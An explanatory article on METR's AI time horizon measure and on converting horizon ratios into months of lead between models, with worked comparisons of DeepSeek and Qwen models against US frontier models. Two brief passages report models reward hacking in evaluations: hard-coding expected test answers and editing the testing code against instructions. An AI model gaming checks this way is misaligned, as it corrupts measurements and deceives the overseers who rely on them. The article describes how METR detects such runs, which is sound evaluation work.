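# Using AI task time horizons to measure how far one model is ahead of another

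## What a task time horizon is and how METR estimates it

How far the best AI model is ahead of the next one matters because it bears on whether one developer could pull away from the rest or several will stay close together. A developer with a year's lead can act on its own judgement for that year, but if the lead is only a few weeks, rivals will have something comparable before most of its decisions take effect.

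Benchmark scores do not show very well how far one AI model is ahead of another. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a set way of marking them. A model that scores 80% is presumably better than one that scores 70%, but those ten points do not correspond to any known amount of progress. Once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores bunch up at the top, and researchers move to a harder benchmark whose scores have no common unit with the old ones. Partly for this reason, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a different kind of scale, meant to cover both GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the leading models of 2025.

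METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to finish it, and rates each model by the length of task it can manage. This only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which is roughly true of METR's tasks. In their paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in models' average success rates. In the announcement that went with the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers suggested that this is because models seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out any single step.

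A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it, according to a curve that METR fits to the model's results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, uses GPT-4 as an example. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. This means that, working by itself, it succeeds about half the time at computer tasks that take a person four minutes, such as looking up a fact on the web. In METR's original paper, horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to a little under two hours for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. If one model's horizon is one hour and another's is two hours, the second handles tasks twice as long at the same reliability. Because the best models' horizons have doubled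 at a fairly steady pace, that ratio can also be converted into a lead in months.

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people, and not, as many readers assume, how long the model can work by itself. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write a program in one go where a person would go back and forth, and they need to look fewer things up. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore finish a two-hour task in half an hour, and a model that spent ten hours on a ten-minute task would get no credit for the extra time. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work could be split among a thousand people. A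 long task, in METR's sense, is one like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

### The tasks

METR estimates every horizon from a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that the models attempt. The first version, TH1.0, had 170 tasks and came out with the paper in March 2025. TH1.1 replaced it in January 2026 and has 228. METR has since introduced a third suite, TH2, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Its tasks are much longer and more open-ended, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most published horizons, and nearly all the published analysis of the method, use TH1.0 and TH1.1.

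The tasks in TH1.1 come from three collections. HCAST, a set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, supplies 157. Another 66 are "software atomic actions", tiny single-step tasks that METR wrote to rate very weak models. The remaining 5 are day-long research engineering problems in machine learning from RE-Bench.

The paper's example tasks take people from three seconds to eight hours. In the shortest, the model picks the shell script out of four file names. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to go by, takes just under an hour. In the eight-hour task, the model has to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times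 faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

Many of the 228 tasks are variations on one another, and together they fall into 79 families. One family, for example, includes making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one. A model that can make one crossword can probably make another, so results from the same family are not independent evidence. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private so that they don't end up in developers' training data.

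### Timing people

To find out how long a task takes, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it. They have about five years of experience on average, and most graduated from highly ranked universities. They get the same instructions as the models and work in the same computer environment, while METR records their screens to prevent cheating. METR pays bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. Typically about four people attempt each task.

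METR then computes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times differ by ratios (one person takes three times as long as another) and because it predicted the models' success better. In a 2026 METR article on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa estimated that using the ordinary average would make human times about 25% longer.

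Leaving out the failed attempts is a bigger decision, since only 286 of the 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks in the original paper succeeded. METR argues that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as lacking the particular expertise, getting bored, or giving up early because the pay scheme made it worthwhile to move on to an easier task. But someone who works on a task for six hours and fails has provided some evidence that it takes more than six hours. METR discards that evidence, so its human times are probably too short, particularly for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

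Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to METR's human contractors and estimated their time horizon at about an hour and a half. This is surprisingly short, since METR paid them for up to eight hours on a task. The team regards the figure as artificially low, for the reasons just given, and does not use it as a threshold for models.

For 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, METR relies on an expert's estimate of how long a person would take, because nobody tried the task, nobody succeeded, or too few people succeeded to give a usable measurement. The share is far higher among long tasks. When METR released TH1.1, it reported that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

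Human times are imprecise even where METR measured them. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same task and concluded that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task that METR lists at two hours based on an estimate could easily take forty minutes or five hours. Any single human time is therefore unreliable, though averaging several attempts helps, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel across a couple of hundred tasks.

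### Running the models

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it work on a computer, METR puts it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and runs it in a loop. The model issues a command, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit on time or text. METR first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes any failures caused by the set-up rather than the model.

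Strictly speaking, a time horizon measures a model together with its scaffold, so changing the software can change the estimate. When METR moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria, and GPT-4o's horizon fell from about 9 minutes there to 6 minutes in Inspect. On the larger TH1.1 suite, the differences between the two systems were very small.

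After the practice round, METR runs the model on the real suite, about six times per task (the original paper used eight), because a model can succeed on one try and fail on the next. A program scores every attempt. Some tasks are naturally pass or fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a passing threshold that matches human performance. For the RE-Bench tasks, which METR treats as all eight hours long, the threshold is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

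METR then checks for reward hacking, since models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and counting those runs as successes would inflate the time horizon. It flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review them and decide which results to change. METR also checks whether the model had a large enough allowance to finish. The whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks per model.

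### Fitting the curve

METR now has a list of tasks with their human times and, for each one, how often the model passed. Short tasks mostly have high pass rates and long ones low pass rates, with plenty of exceptions. The next step is to draw a smooth falling curve through this cloud of points. METR uses a logistic curve, a standard S-shape for probabilities, which Nguyen and Fithian write as follows, with p for the chance of success and t for the human time:

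log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Odds of 4 mean four successes for every failure, or an 80% chance of success. On the right, a stands for the model's general strength and b for how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. Because the equation uses the base-2 logarithm of t, each doubling of task length lowers the log odds by b.

For each model, METR's software finds the values of a and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of the size of its family, so sixteen tasks from one family count as much as four unrelated tasks. METR writes the same equation a little differently, with the horizon itself as one of the two unknowns.

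The horizon t can be calculated from a and b. At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so a = b · log₂(t), which gives t = 2^(a/b). At an 80% chance the odds are 4, whose natural logarithm is about 1.39, so t = 2^((a − 1.39)/b).

Suppose a hypothetical model has a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, with t in minutes. Dividing 4.2 by 0.6 gives 7, and 2 to the power of 7 is 128, so the 50% horizon is 128 minutes, or just over two hours. For the 80% horizon, subtracting 1.39 from 4.2 gives 2.81, and dividing that by 0.6 gives about 4.7. Since 2 to the power of 4.7 is about 26, the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. On the same curve, the model has a more than 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and about a 24% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

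The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. It is five times shorter here, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter for real models. This ratio depends only on b. A flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart, so other reasonable curves through the same points can move them by different amounts. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the marking, because no model could reach a 99% success rate if 2% of the tasks were broken.

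A 50% chance of success could mean that the model reliably does half of the tasks and never manages the rest, or that it has a 50% chance on each one. METR examined this for GPT-5, whose horizon under TH1.0 was 2 hours and 17 minutes, using tasks between an hour and a half and three hours long. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So two tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and the horizon averages over these differences.

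### Where the confidence interval comes from

That variety is also the main reason METR reports a range around every horizon. The range estimates how much the horizon would have differed if METR had written a different set of 228 tasks.

METR cannot write another task suite just to see how much the horizon would change, so it simulates new suites by resampling the one it has. A computer draws 79 families at random from the 79, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each chosen task, in the same way. Finally, it fits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval.

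The ranges are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. Under TH1.0, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa could not tell whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. The upper bound was so high because the suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail, which left little data to fit that end of the curve. The additional long tasks in TH1.1 narrowed the interval to roughly 3 to 12 hours, but the estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, again suffered from a shortage of long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, though Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 literally.

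Resampling accounts for chance in which tasks were chosen and how individual runs turned out, but it treats the human times as exact, even though they are very uncertain. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the intervals grew by only 14%.

### Why TH1.0 and TH1.1 figures do not mix

A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. TH1.1 was a fairly modest revision of TH1.0, but it gave noticeably different horizons for the same models. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST. It also removed 15 and edited 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the marking had errors or the task was too easy to cheat on.

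| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these shifts are within the old confidence intervals, and METR attributes them mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. Horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the growth of horizons since 2023 look faster.

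Comparing one model's TH1.0 horizon with another's TH1.1 horizon can misstate the lead between them. This mistake is easy to make because METR recalculated only 14 of its 33 models for TH1.1. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was not among the 14 and has a TH1.0 horizon of 109 minutes. GPT-5's TH1.0 horizon is 138 minutes, about 27% longer. Using GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon of 214 minutes instead would make its horizon appear almost twice as long as Grok 4's, even though neither model has changed.

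Using one suite for both models avoids that mistake, but the size of the gap still depends on the suite. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's under TH1.0 and 1.5 times under TH1.1. Estimates also changed on 3 March 2026, when METR corrected an error in its fitting software that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figures in the table predate it.

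### What METR cautions against reading into the number

METR openly says that its tasks differ from real work. The instructions are complete, the goal is clear and a program can check the result. Nobody needs to know a project's history or ask a colleague what the client meant. Few tasks penalize a single mistake, and almost nothing in the environment changes unless the model changes it. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" common in real work, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. Performance improved at a similar rate on both.

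The people METR timed were also new to each task. On a few real problems from one of METR's own software projects, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success on these problems fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers', so METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

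A time horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't apply to every other kind of work. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with every task under two hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model gets it right at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are hard to spot.

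These cautions matter less for a comparison between two models than for either horizon alone. If METR's contractors were all half as fast as the people we care about, every human time and every horizon would be twice too long, but the ratio between two horizons would be the same. An error that grows with the length of the task does not cancel. Kwa mentions a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so if the estimators consistently guessed too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how fast horizons grew in 2025. The same error would distort the measured lead of one model over another, because the leading model's horizon depends more on the long tasks.

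## Turning a difference in horizons into months

Trend conversion turns a ratio of horizons into months by multiplying the number of doublings between two models by the time each doubling takes. A model with a quarter of the leader's horizon is two doublings behind, so if the best models' horizons double every four months, it is eight months behind. The crossing method instead looks up when a frontier model first reached the trailing model's horizon, without using a growth rate. The two methods' answers for the same pair of models can differ by nearly a factor of two, mainly because horizons have not grown at a constant rate.

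Both methods work with the data METR published in June 2025. The data include horizons for six open-weight models from China, four by DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, in the same file as METR's figures for the earlier frontier models. METR ran each of the six models eight times on each of 131 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench. A language model screened the runs for cheating, and METR scored the flagged ones as zero. The most common forms of cheating were hard-coding the expected test answers and editing the testing code against instructions. METR spent only about one working day per model on finding a good set-up, less than it had spent on some earlier models. A better set-up might have raised the six horizons, in which case the lags below are somewhat too long.

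### Trend conversion

The leader in that file is o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025, with a horizon of 92 minutes (94 in METR's later tables). DeepSeek-R1-0528, which DeepSeek released six weeks later on 28 May, had 31 minutes. Trend conversion starts from the number of doublings between them:

gap = log₂(H_leader / H_follower)

Here the ratio is 2.96 and the gap is 1.56 doublings. R1-0528's horizon would have to double once and then grow by almost half again to match o3's. (At the 80% horizon the two are further apart, by about 2.4 doublings.) The gap in months is then

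months = gap × doubling time

The result depends heavily on which doubling time goes in. METR has published several, and three of them give the following.

| Doubling time | Gap in months | With release dates added |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (frontier models since 2019) | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| 165 days (TH1.0, since 2023) | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 131 days (TH1.1, since 2023) | 6.7 | 8.1 |

METR's "7 months" is rounded from a fitted value of 196 days, or about six and a half months. Using the fitted value would lower the 11.0 months to 10.1.

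The middle column gives the time the frontier needed to climb from R1-0528's horizon to o3's. The lag is a little longer, because R1-0528 came out after o3 and the clock kept running in between. To see how the release dates enter, suppose that the frontier doubles every D months and that the leader sits exactly on this trend. At any date t, the frontier's horizon is then

H(t) = H_leader · 2^((t − t_leader) / D)

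The frontier passed the follower's horizon when H(t) equalled H_follower. Solving for t gives t_leader − gap × D, and the lag runs from that date to the follower's release:

lag = gap × D + (t_follower − t_leader)

For o3 and R1-0528 the last term is 42 days, or 1.4 months. If the follower came out before the leader, the term is negative and the lag gets shorter.

The assumption that the leader is on the trend line matters more than the release dates. If every frontier model were on the line, the choice of leader would not change the lag. But at 165 days per doubling, R1-0528's lag is 7.5 months when measured from o1 (OpenAI, December 2024, 39 minutes), 7.4 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025, 54 minutes) and 9.9 months from o3. The lag from o3 is longer because o3 was well above the line through the other two, and the formula converts that jump into months at the usual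 rate.

Jumps like this are common because the frontier moves only when somebody releases a better model. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, and half a year later GPT-4o had only 9.2. Then, 38 days after GPT-4o, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 18.2 minutes. A trend line smooths these jumps into steady growth, which is reasonable over several years but can be badly wrong over the few months that separate a leader from a follower.

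### The crossing method

The crossing method needs only a list of frontier models with their horizons and release dates. It finds the earliest model on the list whose horizon equals or exceeds the follower's. The lag is the time from that model's release to the follower's release.

R1-0528 has a horizon of 31 minutes. The first model on the list to reach that is o1, at 39 minutes; the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls just short, at 29. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, 174 days before R1-0528, so the lag is 5.7 months. This fits METR's reading of the data, that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were at about the level of frontier models from late 2024.

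The table below applies the method to all six models. For comparison, the last column gives the lag calculated by trend conversion, using 165 days per doubling and comparing each follower with the model that had the longest horizon when the follower came out.

| Model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | First earlier model to reach it | Lag by crossing (months) | Lag by trend (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
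| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5.2 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18.5 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 26.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved version (October 2024) | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved version (October 2024) | 5.0 | 7.6 |
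| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31.2 | o1 (December 2024) | 5.7 | 9.9 |

Measured by crossing, the two Qwen models were well over a year behind, and the DeepSeek models were three to six months behind. DeepSeek came closest with R1 in January 2025, when few other developers had a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its lag grew again that spring as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 came out.

The single figures are fragile, though, because a difference of seconds in a horizon can change the lag by months. DeepSeek-V3's horizon is 18.47 minutes and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is 18.22. If V3's had been a quarter of a minute shorter, the search would have stopped at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and the lag would have been 6.2 months instead of 3.4. The effect is larger for Qwen2.5-72B, whose horizon fell 12 seconds short of GPT-4's, so its lag is counted from March 2023.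 If its horizon had been 13 seconds longer, the search would have moved on to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and the lag would have been 10.4 months instead of 18.2. METR's confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish horizons that differ by seconds.

V3's lag looks too short because V3 was nearly compared with an older model, and Qwen2.5's looks too long because it was nearly compared with a newer one. Both errors arise because the method jumps from one release date to the next, and the jump is largest where the frontier went longest without improving. For example, if two followers in the summer of 2024 had horizons of 8.5 and 9.5 minutes, the search would stop at November 2023 for the weaker model and June 2024 for the stronger one. One minute of horizon would change the lag by seven and a half months.

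A simple fix is to draw a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, between each frontier model's horizon and the next, and read the crossing date off the line. R1-0528's 31 minutes is about a quarter of the way from the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, so the line reaches it in early November 2024 and the lag becomes 6.8 months. DeepSeek-V3's lag becomes 6.0 months, V3-0324's 6.1 and R1's 3.3, while Qwen2.5-72B's stays at about 18. A difference of a few seconds in a model's horizon now changes its lag by only days. No model on the market in early November 2024 had a 31-minute horizon, but developers improve their models between releases, so the line is probably closer to what they had internally than a frontier that rises only at release dates.

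The line makes every lag a little longer. The first model to reach a horizon has usually overshot it, so plain crossing treats the follower as having matched a better model. The difference is large for Qwen2-72B, which had a horizon of 2.2 minutes. The only frontier models on either side are GPT-3.5, at 0.6 minutes, and GPT-4, at 5.4. Plain crossing measures the lag from GPT-4, whose horizon was more than twice as long, so its estimate of 14.8 months is too short. The line gives 19.6 months, but that is little more than a guess because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were released a year apart.

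### Why the two methods disagree

For R1-0528, trend conversion at 165 days per doubling gives a lag of 9.9 months, and crossing gives 5.7. About 3 of the 4.2 months between them come from how fast the frontier was moving at the time. The frontier's horizon went from 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024 to 92 minutes with o3 in April 2025, which is 1.23 doublings in 132 days, or one every 107 days. At that pace, the 1.56 doublings between R1-0528 and o3 would take 167 days instead of 259, and adding the 42 days between the two releases gives a lag of 6.9 months. The remaining 1.2 months come from the overshoot just described, since o1's horizon was a third of a doubling longer than R1-0528's.

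So 165 days overstated this lag because it is an average over a period that included much slower progress. In the fourteen months between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024), the frontier time horizon grew by about three quarters of a doubling, a pace of one doubling every year and a half. In the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, it grew by more than three doublings, or one about every 100 days.

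The same average understated the lag of the Qwen models. The frontier had barely improved for most of the previous year, so one has to go back 18 months to find a frontier model as weak as Qwen2.5-72B. Trend conversion assumes ordinary progress and gives a lag of only a year. An average doubling time therefore understates a follower's lag after a period of slow frontier progress and overstates it after a fast one.

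### How fast the frontier doubles

Published doubling times range from about three to seven months. Most of the spread comes from which models are included in the fit, and some comes from the task suite.

| Frontier models included | Task suite | Doubling time in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | TH1.0 | 196 (162–223) |
| Since 2019 | TH1.1, with TH1.0 figures for models before 2023 | 196 |
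| Since 2023 | TH1.0 | 165 (129–211) |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | TH1.0 | 109 |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 |
| Since 2019, up to April 2026 | TH1.1, after the March 2026 correction | 188 |
| Since 2023, up to April 2026 | TH1.1, after the March 2026 correction | 129 |
| November 2026 update | TH2 | about 110 (3.6 months) |

The first six rows come from METR's announcement of TH1.1. The two corrected figures come from a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, who took them from METR's results file, which by then covered 26 models. The last is METR's newest estimate, which Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

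Within either suite, later starting dates give shorter doubling times. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the estimate by nearly half under TH1.0 and by more than half under TH1.1. Other analysts have also found shorter doubling times in more recent years. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps.

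Greenblatt's doubling time of 185 days for 2024 differs from METR's 109 days since 2024 largely because of where the count begins. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the last frontier model of that year, to o1 in December 2024, the frontier time horizon doubled about every 180 days. From GPT-4o, the first frontier model of 2024, released in May, to o1, it doubled every 98 days. The second count leaves out the half year before GPT-4o, when the frontier changed little. With so few frontier models per year, one model at the edge of the window can change the estimated doubling time by a factor of almost two.

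The choice of task suite affects the estimated doubling time less than the choice of period does, but more than METR's intervals might suggest. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new figure is inside the old interval, but that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1.0, so a fall of a fifth is fairly large.

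*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the March 2026 correction lowered recent models' horizons by more than earlier ones'. Taken alone, that lengthens the doubling time. Yet the doubling time since 2023 came out at 129 days, slightly shorter than before, presumably because METR had also added new models that were ahead of the old trend. One of these was Claude Opus 4.6, added on 20 February, whose horizon after the correction was about 12 hours. The longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, and by Cotra's account the growth rate of 2019 to 2025, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Even allowing for the very wide interval on the Opus 4.6 estimate, more than half of the year's expected growth seemed to have arrived in under two months.

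Errors in the human times seem to matter less here than for the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis in November 2026 with the uncertainty in human times included, doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that lengthens every task's time by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had stronger people work on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. TH2 may be more exposed to errors of this kind because its human times are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes.

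All of these figures assume exponential growth, because only exponential growth has a constant doubling time. METR compared an exponential curve with a linear one and a hyperbolic one, which grows faster than exponentially, on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the comparison ended before most of the fast period. The doubling time shrinks from 196 days to 109 as the starting date moves forward, which fits either faster-than-exponential growth or exponential growth whose rate changed once. Six or seven years of uneven data can't settle which it is, but converting a gap of a year or less only requires the growth rate over that period.

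### Which doubling time a gap should use

The horizons and the doubling time have to come from the same suite. For example, GPT-4 and o3 were released 764 days, or 25 months, apart. Under TH1.0 their horizons were 5.4 and 94 minutes, a gap of 4.1 doublings, or 185 days per doubling. Under TH1.1 they were 3.5 and 121 minutes, a gap of 5.1 doublings, or 150 days per doubling. The doubling time is shorter under TH1.1 because the same models are more doublings apart. Combining the TH1.0 gap with the TH1.1 doubling time gives 20 months instead of 25. The 8.1-month figure for R1-0528 in the table above is also invalid, because it combines TH1.0 horizons with the 131-day doubling time from TH1.1.

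The doubling time should also come from the right period. A lag is the time since the frontier passed the follower's horizon, so the doubling time should describe the frontier between that date and the leader's release. For R1-0528 and o3, that is roughly November 2024 to April 2025. The published estimate on the same suite that best matches this period is 109 days, for models since 2024. It gives 5.6 months for the gap in horizons and 7.0 months after adding the time between the two releases, close to the 6.8 months from the crossing method with a line drawn between models. The best-known doubling time, seven months, gives a total of 12.3 months and is the worst choice for this pair.

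This advice is somewhat circular, because choosing the period requires a rough idea of the lag. In practice one can start with any recent doubling time, estimate the lag, and adjust the period to match. When the frontier's history on the same suite is available, it is better to look up the date the frontier reached the follower's horizon, because that uses the frontier's actual progress. Trend conversion is useful when no frontier model near the follower's horizon has been measured on the same suite, or when only the two horizons are available. For two models measured on TH2 and released in 2026, the natural doubling time to use is the 3.6 months from METR's November update. A follower with half the leader's horizon would then be between three and four months behind, plus or minus the difference in release dates.

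Trend conversion is also the only way to forecast a lead, but using the frontier's doubling time for this can mislead. People often want a lead to mean how long a follower will need to match the leader's present model, which depends on how fast the follower improves. From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to R1-0528 in May 2025, DeepSeek's best horizon went from 18 to 31 minutes, or about one doubling every 200 days. At that pace DeepSeek would have needed ten months from the release of R1-0528 to reach o3's 92 minutes, although R1-0528 was only six or seven months behind by crossing. Two models released five months apart are a poor basis for a forecast, and a follower can speed up sharply by copying a method that the leader has already shown to work. Still, the time a follower needs to catch up equals the time the frontier took to make the same gain only if the two improve at the same rate.

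### How acceleration shrinks a lead

The lead in months is the gap in doublings times the doubling time, so the same gap equals fewer months when the frontier moves faster. A leader whose horizon is three times the follower's is 1.58 doublings ahead. That is about ten months at 196 days per doubling, under seven months at 129 days, and 5.7 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The follower has not gained on the leader in ability, since the leader still handles tasks three times as long, but the leader was at the follower's current level more recently.

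The Chinese models show how large this effect can be. In June 2024 Qwen2-72B was 2.0 doublings behind GPT-4o, and in May 2025 DeepSeek-R1-0528 was 1.6 doublings behind o3, a gap about a quarter smaller. Over the same eleven months the lag by crossing fell by about three fifths, from 14.8 months to 5.7. Most of that drop came from the American frontier, where time horizons grew slowly through 2023 and early 2024 and then doubled every three or four months. The drop in months therefore overstates how quickly Chinese developers were catching up.

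A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the ratio of the leader's horizon to its own grows. If the frontier horizon doubles every 196 days, a follower six months behind trails by a bit less than one doubling, so the leader's horizon is 1.9 times as long. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months and the lag is still six months, the leader's horizon is 3.2 times as long. Reports that a country or company is "about six months behind" can therefore be true for years while the difference in what the models can do keeps growing.

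The lead in months is the better guide to how long the leader can act before rivals have something comparable, provided the rivals keep pace, while the gap in doublings is the better guide to how much more the leader can do in the meantime. A large gap that lasts three months may matter more than a small one that lasts a year.

Both numbers describe software work, and AI progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have aimed their training at those fields, where a computer can check the answers. If other kinds of work did not speed up, a follower that is five months behind in software could be much further behind elsewhere, because the frontier there would have taken longer to make the same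 progress.

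## Whether a doubling means the same at every length and reliability

Trend conversion gives every doubling the same number of months. A follower whose horizon must grow from 5 minutes to 10 minutes counts as just as far behind as one whose horizon must grow from 5 hours to 10 hours, and the formula is the same for 50% and 80% horizons. This is fair only if doubling the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by about the same amount at every length. On METR's tasks, that is roughly true over most of the range. It is not true between about 2 and 30 minutes, where five of the six Chinese followers in METR's June 2025 data have their horizons.

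### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In its logistic curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time lowers a model's log odds of success by a fixed amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They fitted two statistical models to METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

The first replaces the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline can only rise, and all 26 AIs share it. METR had tried splines without improving its predictions, probably because it gave each AI a separate one.

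The second is an item-response model, a kind of model that exam boards use to rate students and questions at the same time. It gives each AI an ability α and each task a difficulty θ, and the chance of success p depends on the two together:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · θ

The constant β is the same for every AI. A task's difficulty θ is the value of the shared spline at its human time, plus one random amount for its family and another for the task itself. So two half-hour tasks can differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family tend to be hard or easy together.

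Nguyen and Fithian used 5-fold cross-validation to test whether the extra flexibility helped. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group with models fitted to the other four. Splitting by family matters because results on a 5×5 crossword help a model predict results on a 3×3 one. They compared the two new models with a logistic curve that is equally steep for every AI, which already predicts better than METR's standard version. Both new models predicted better on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs whose time horizons METR puts between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly identical.

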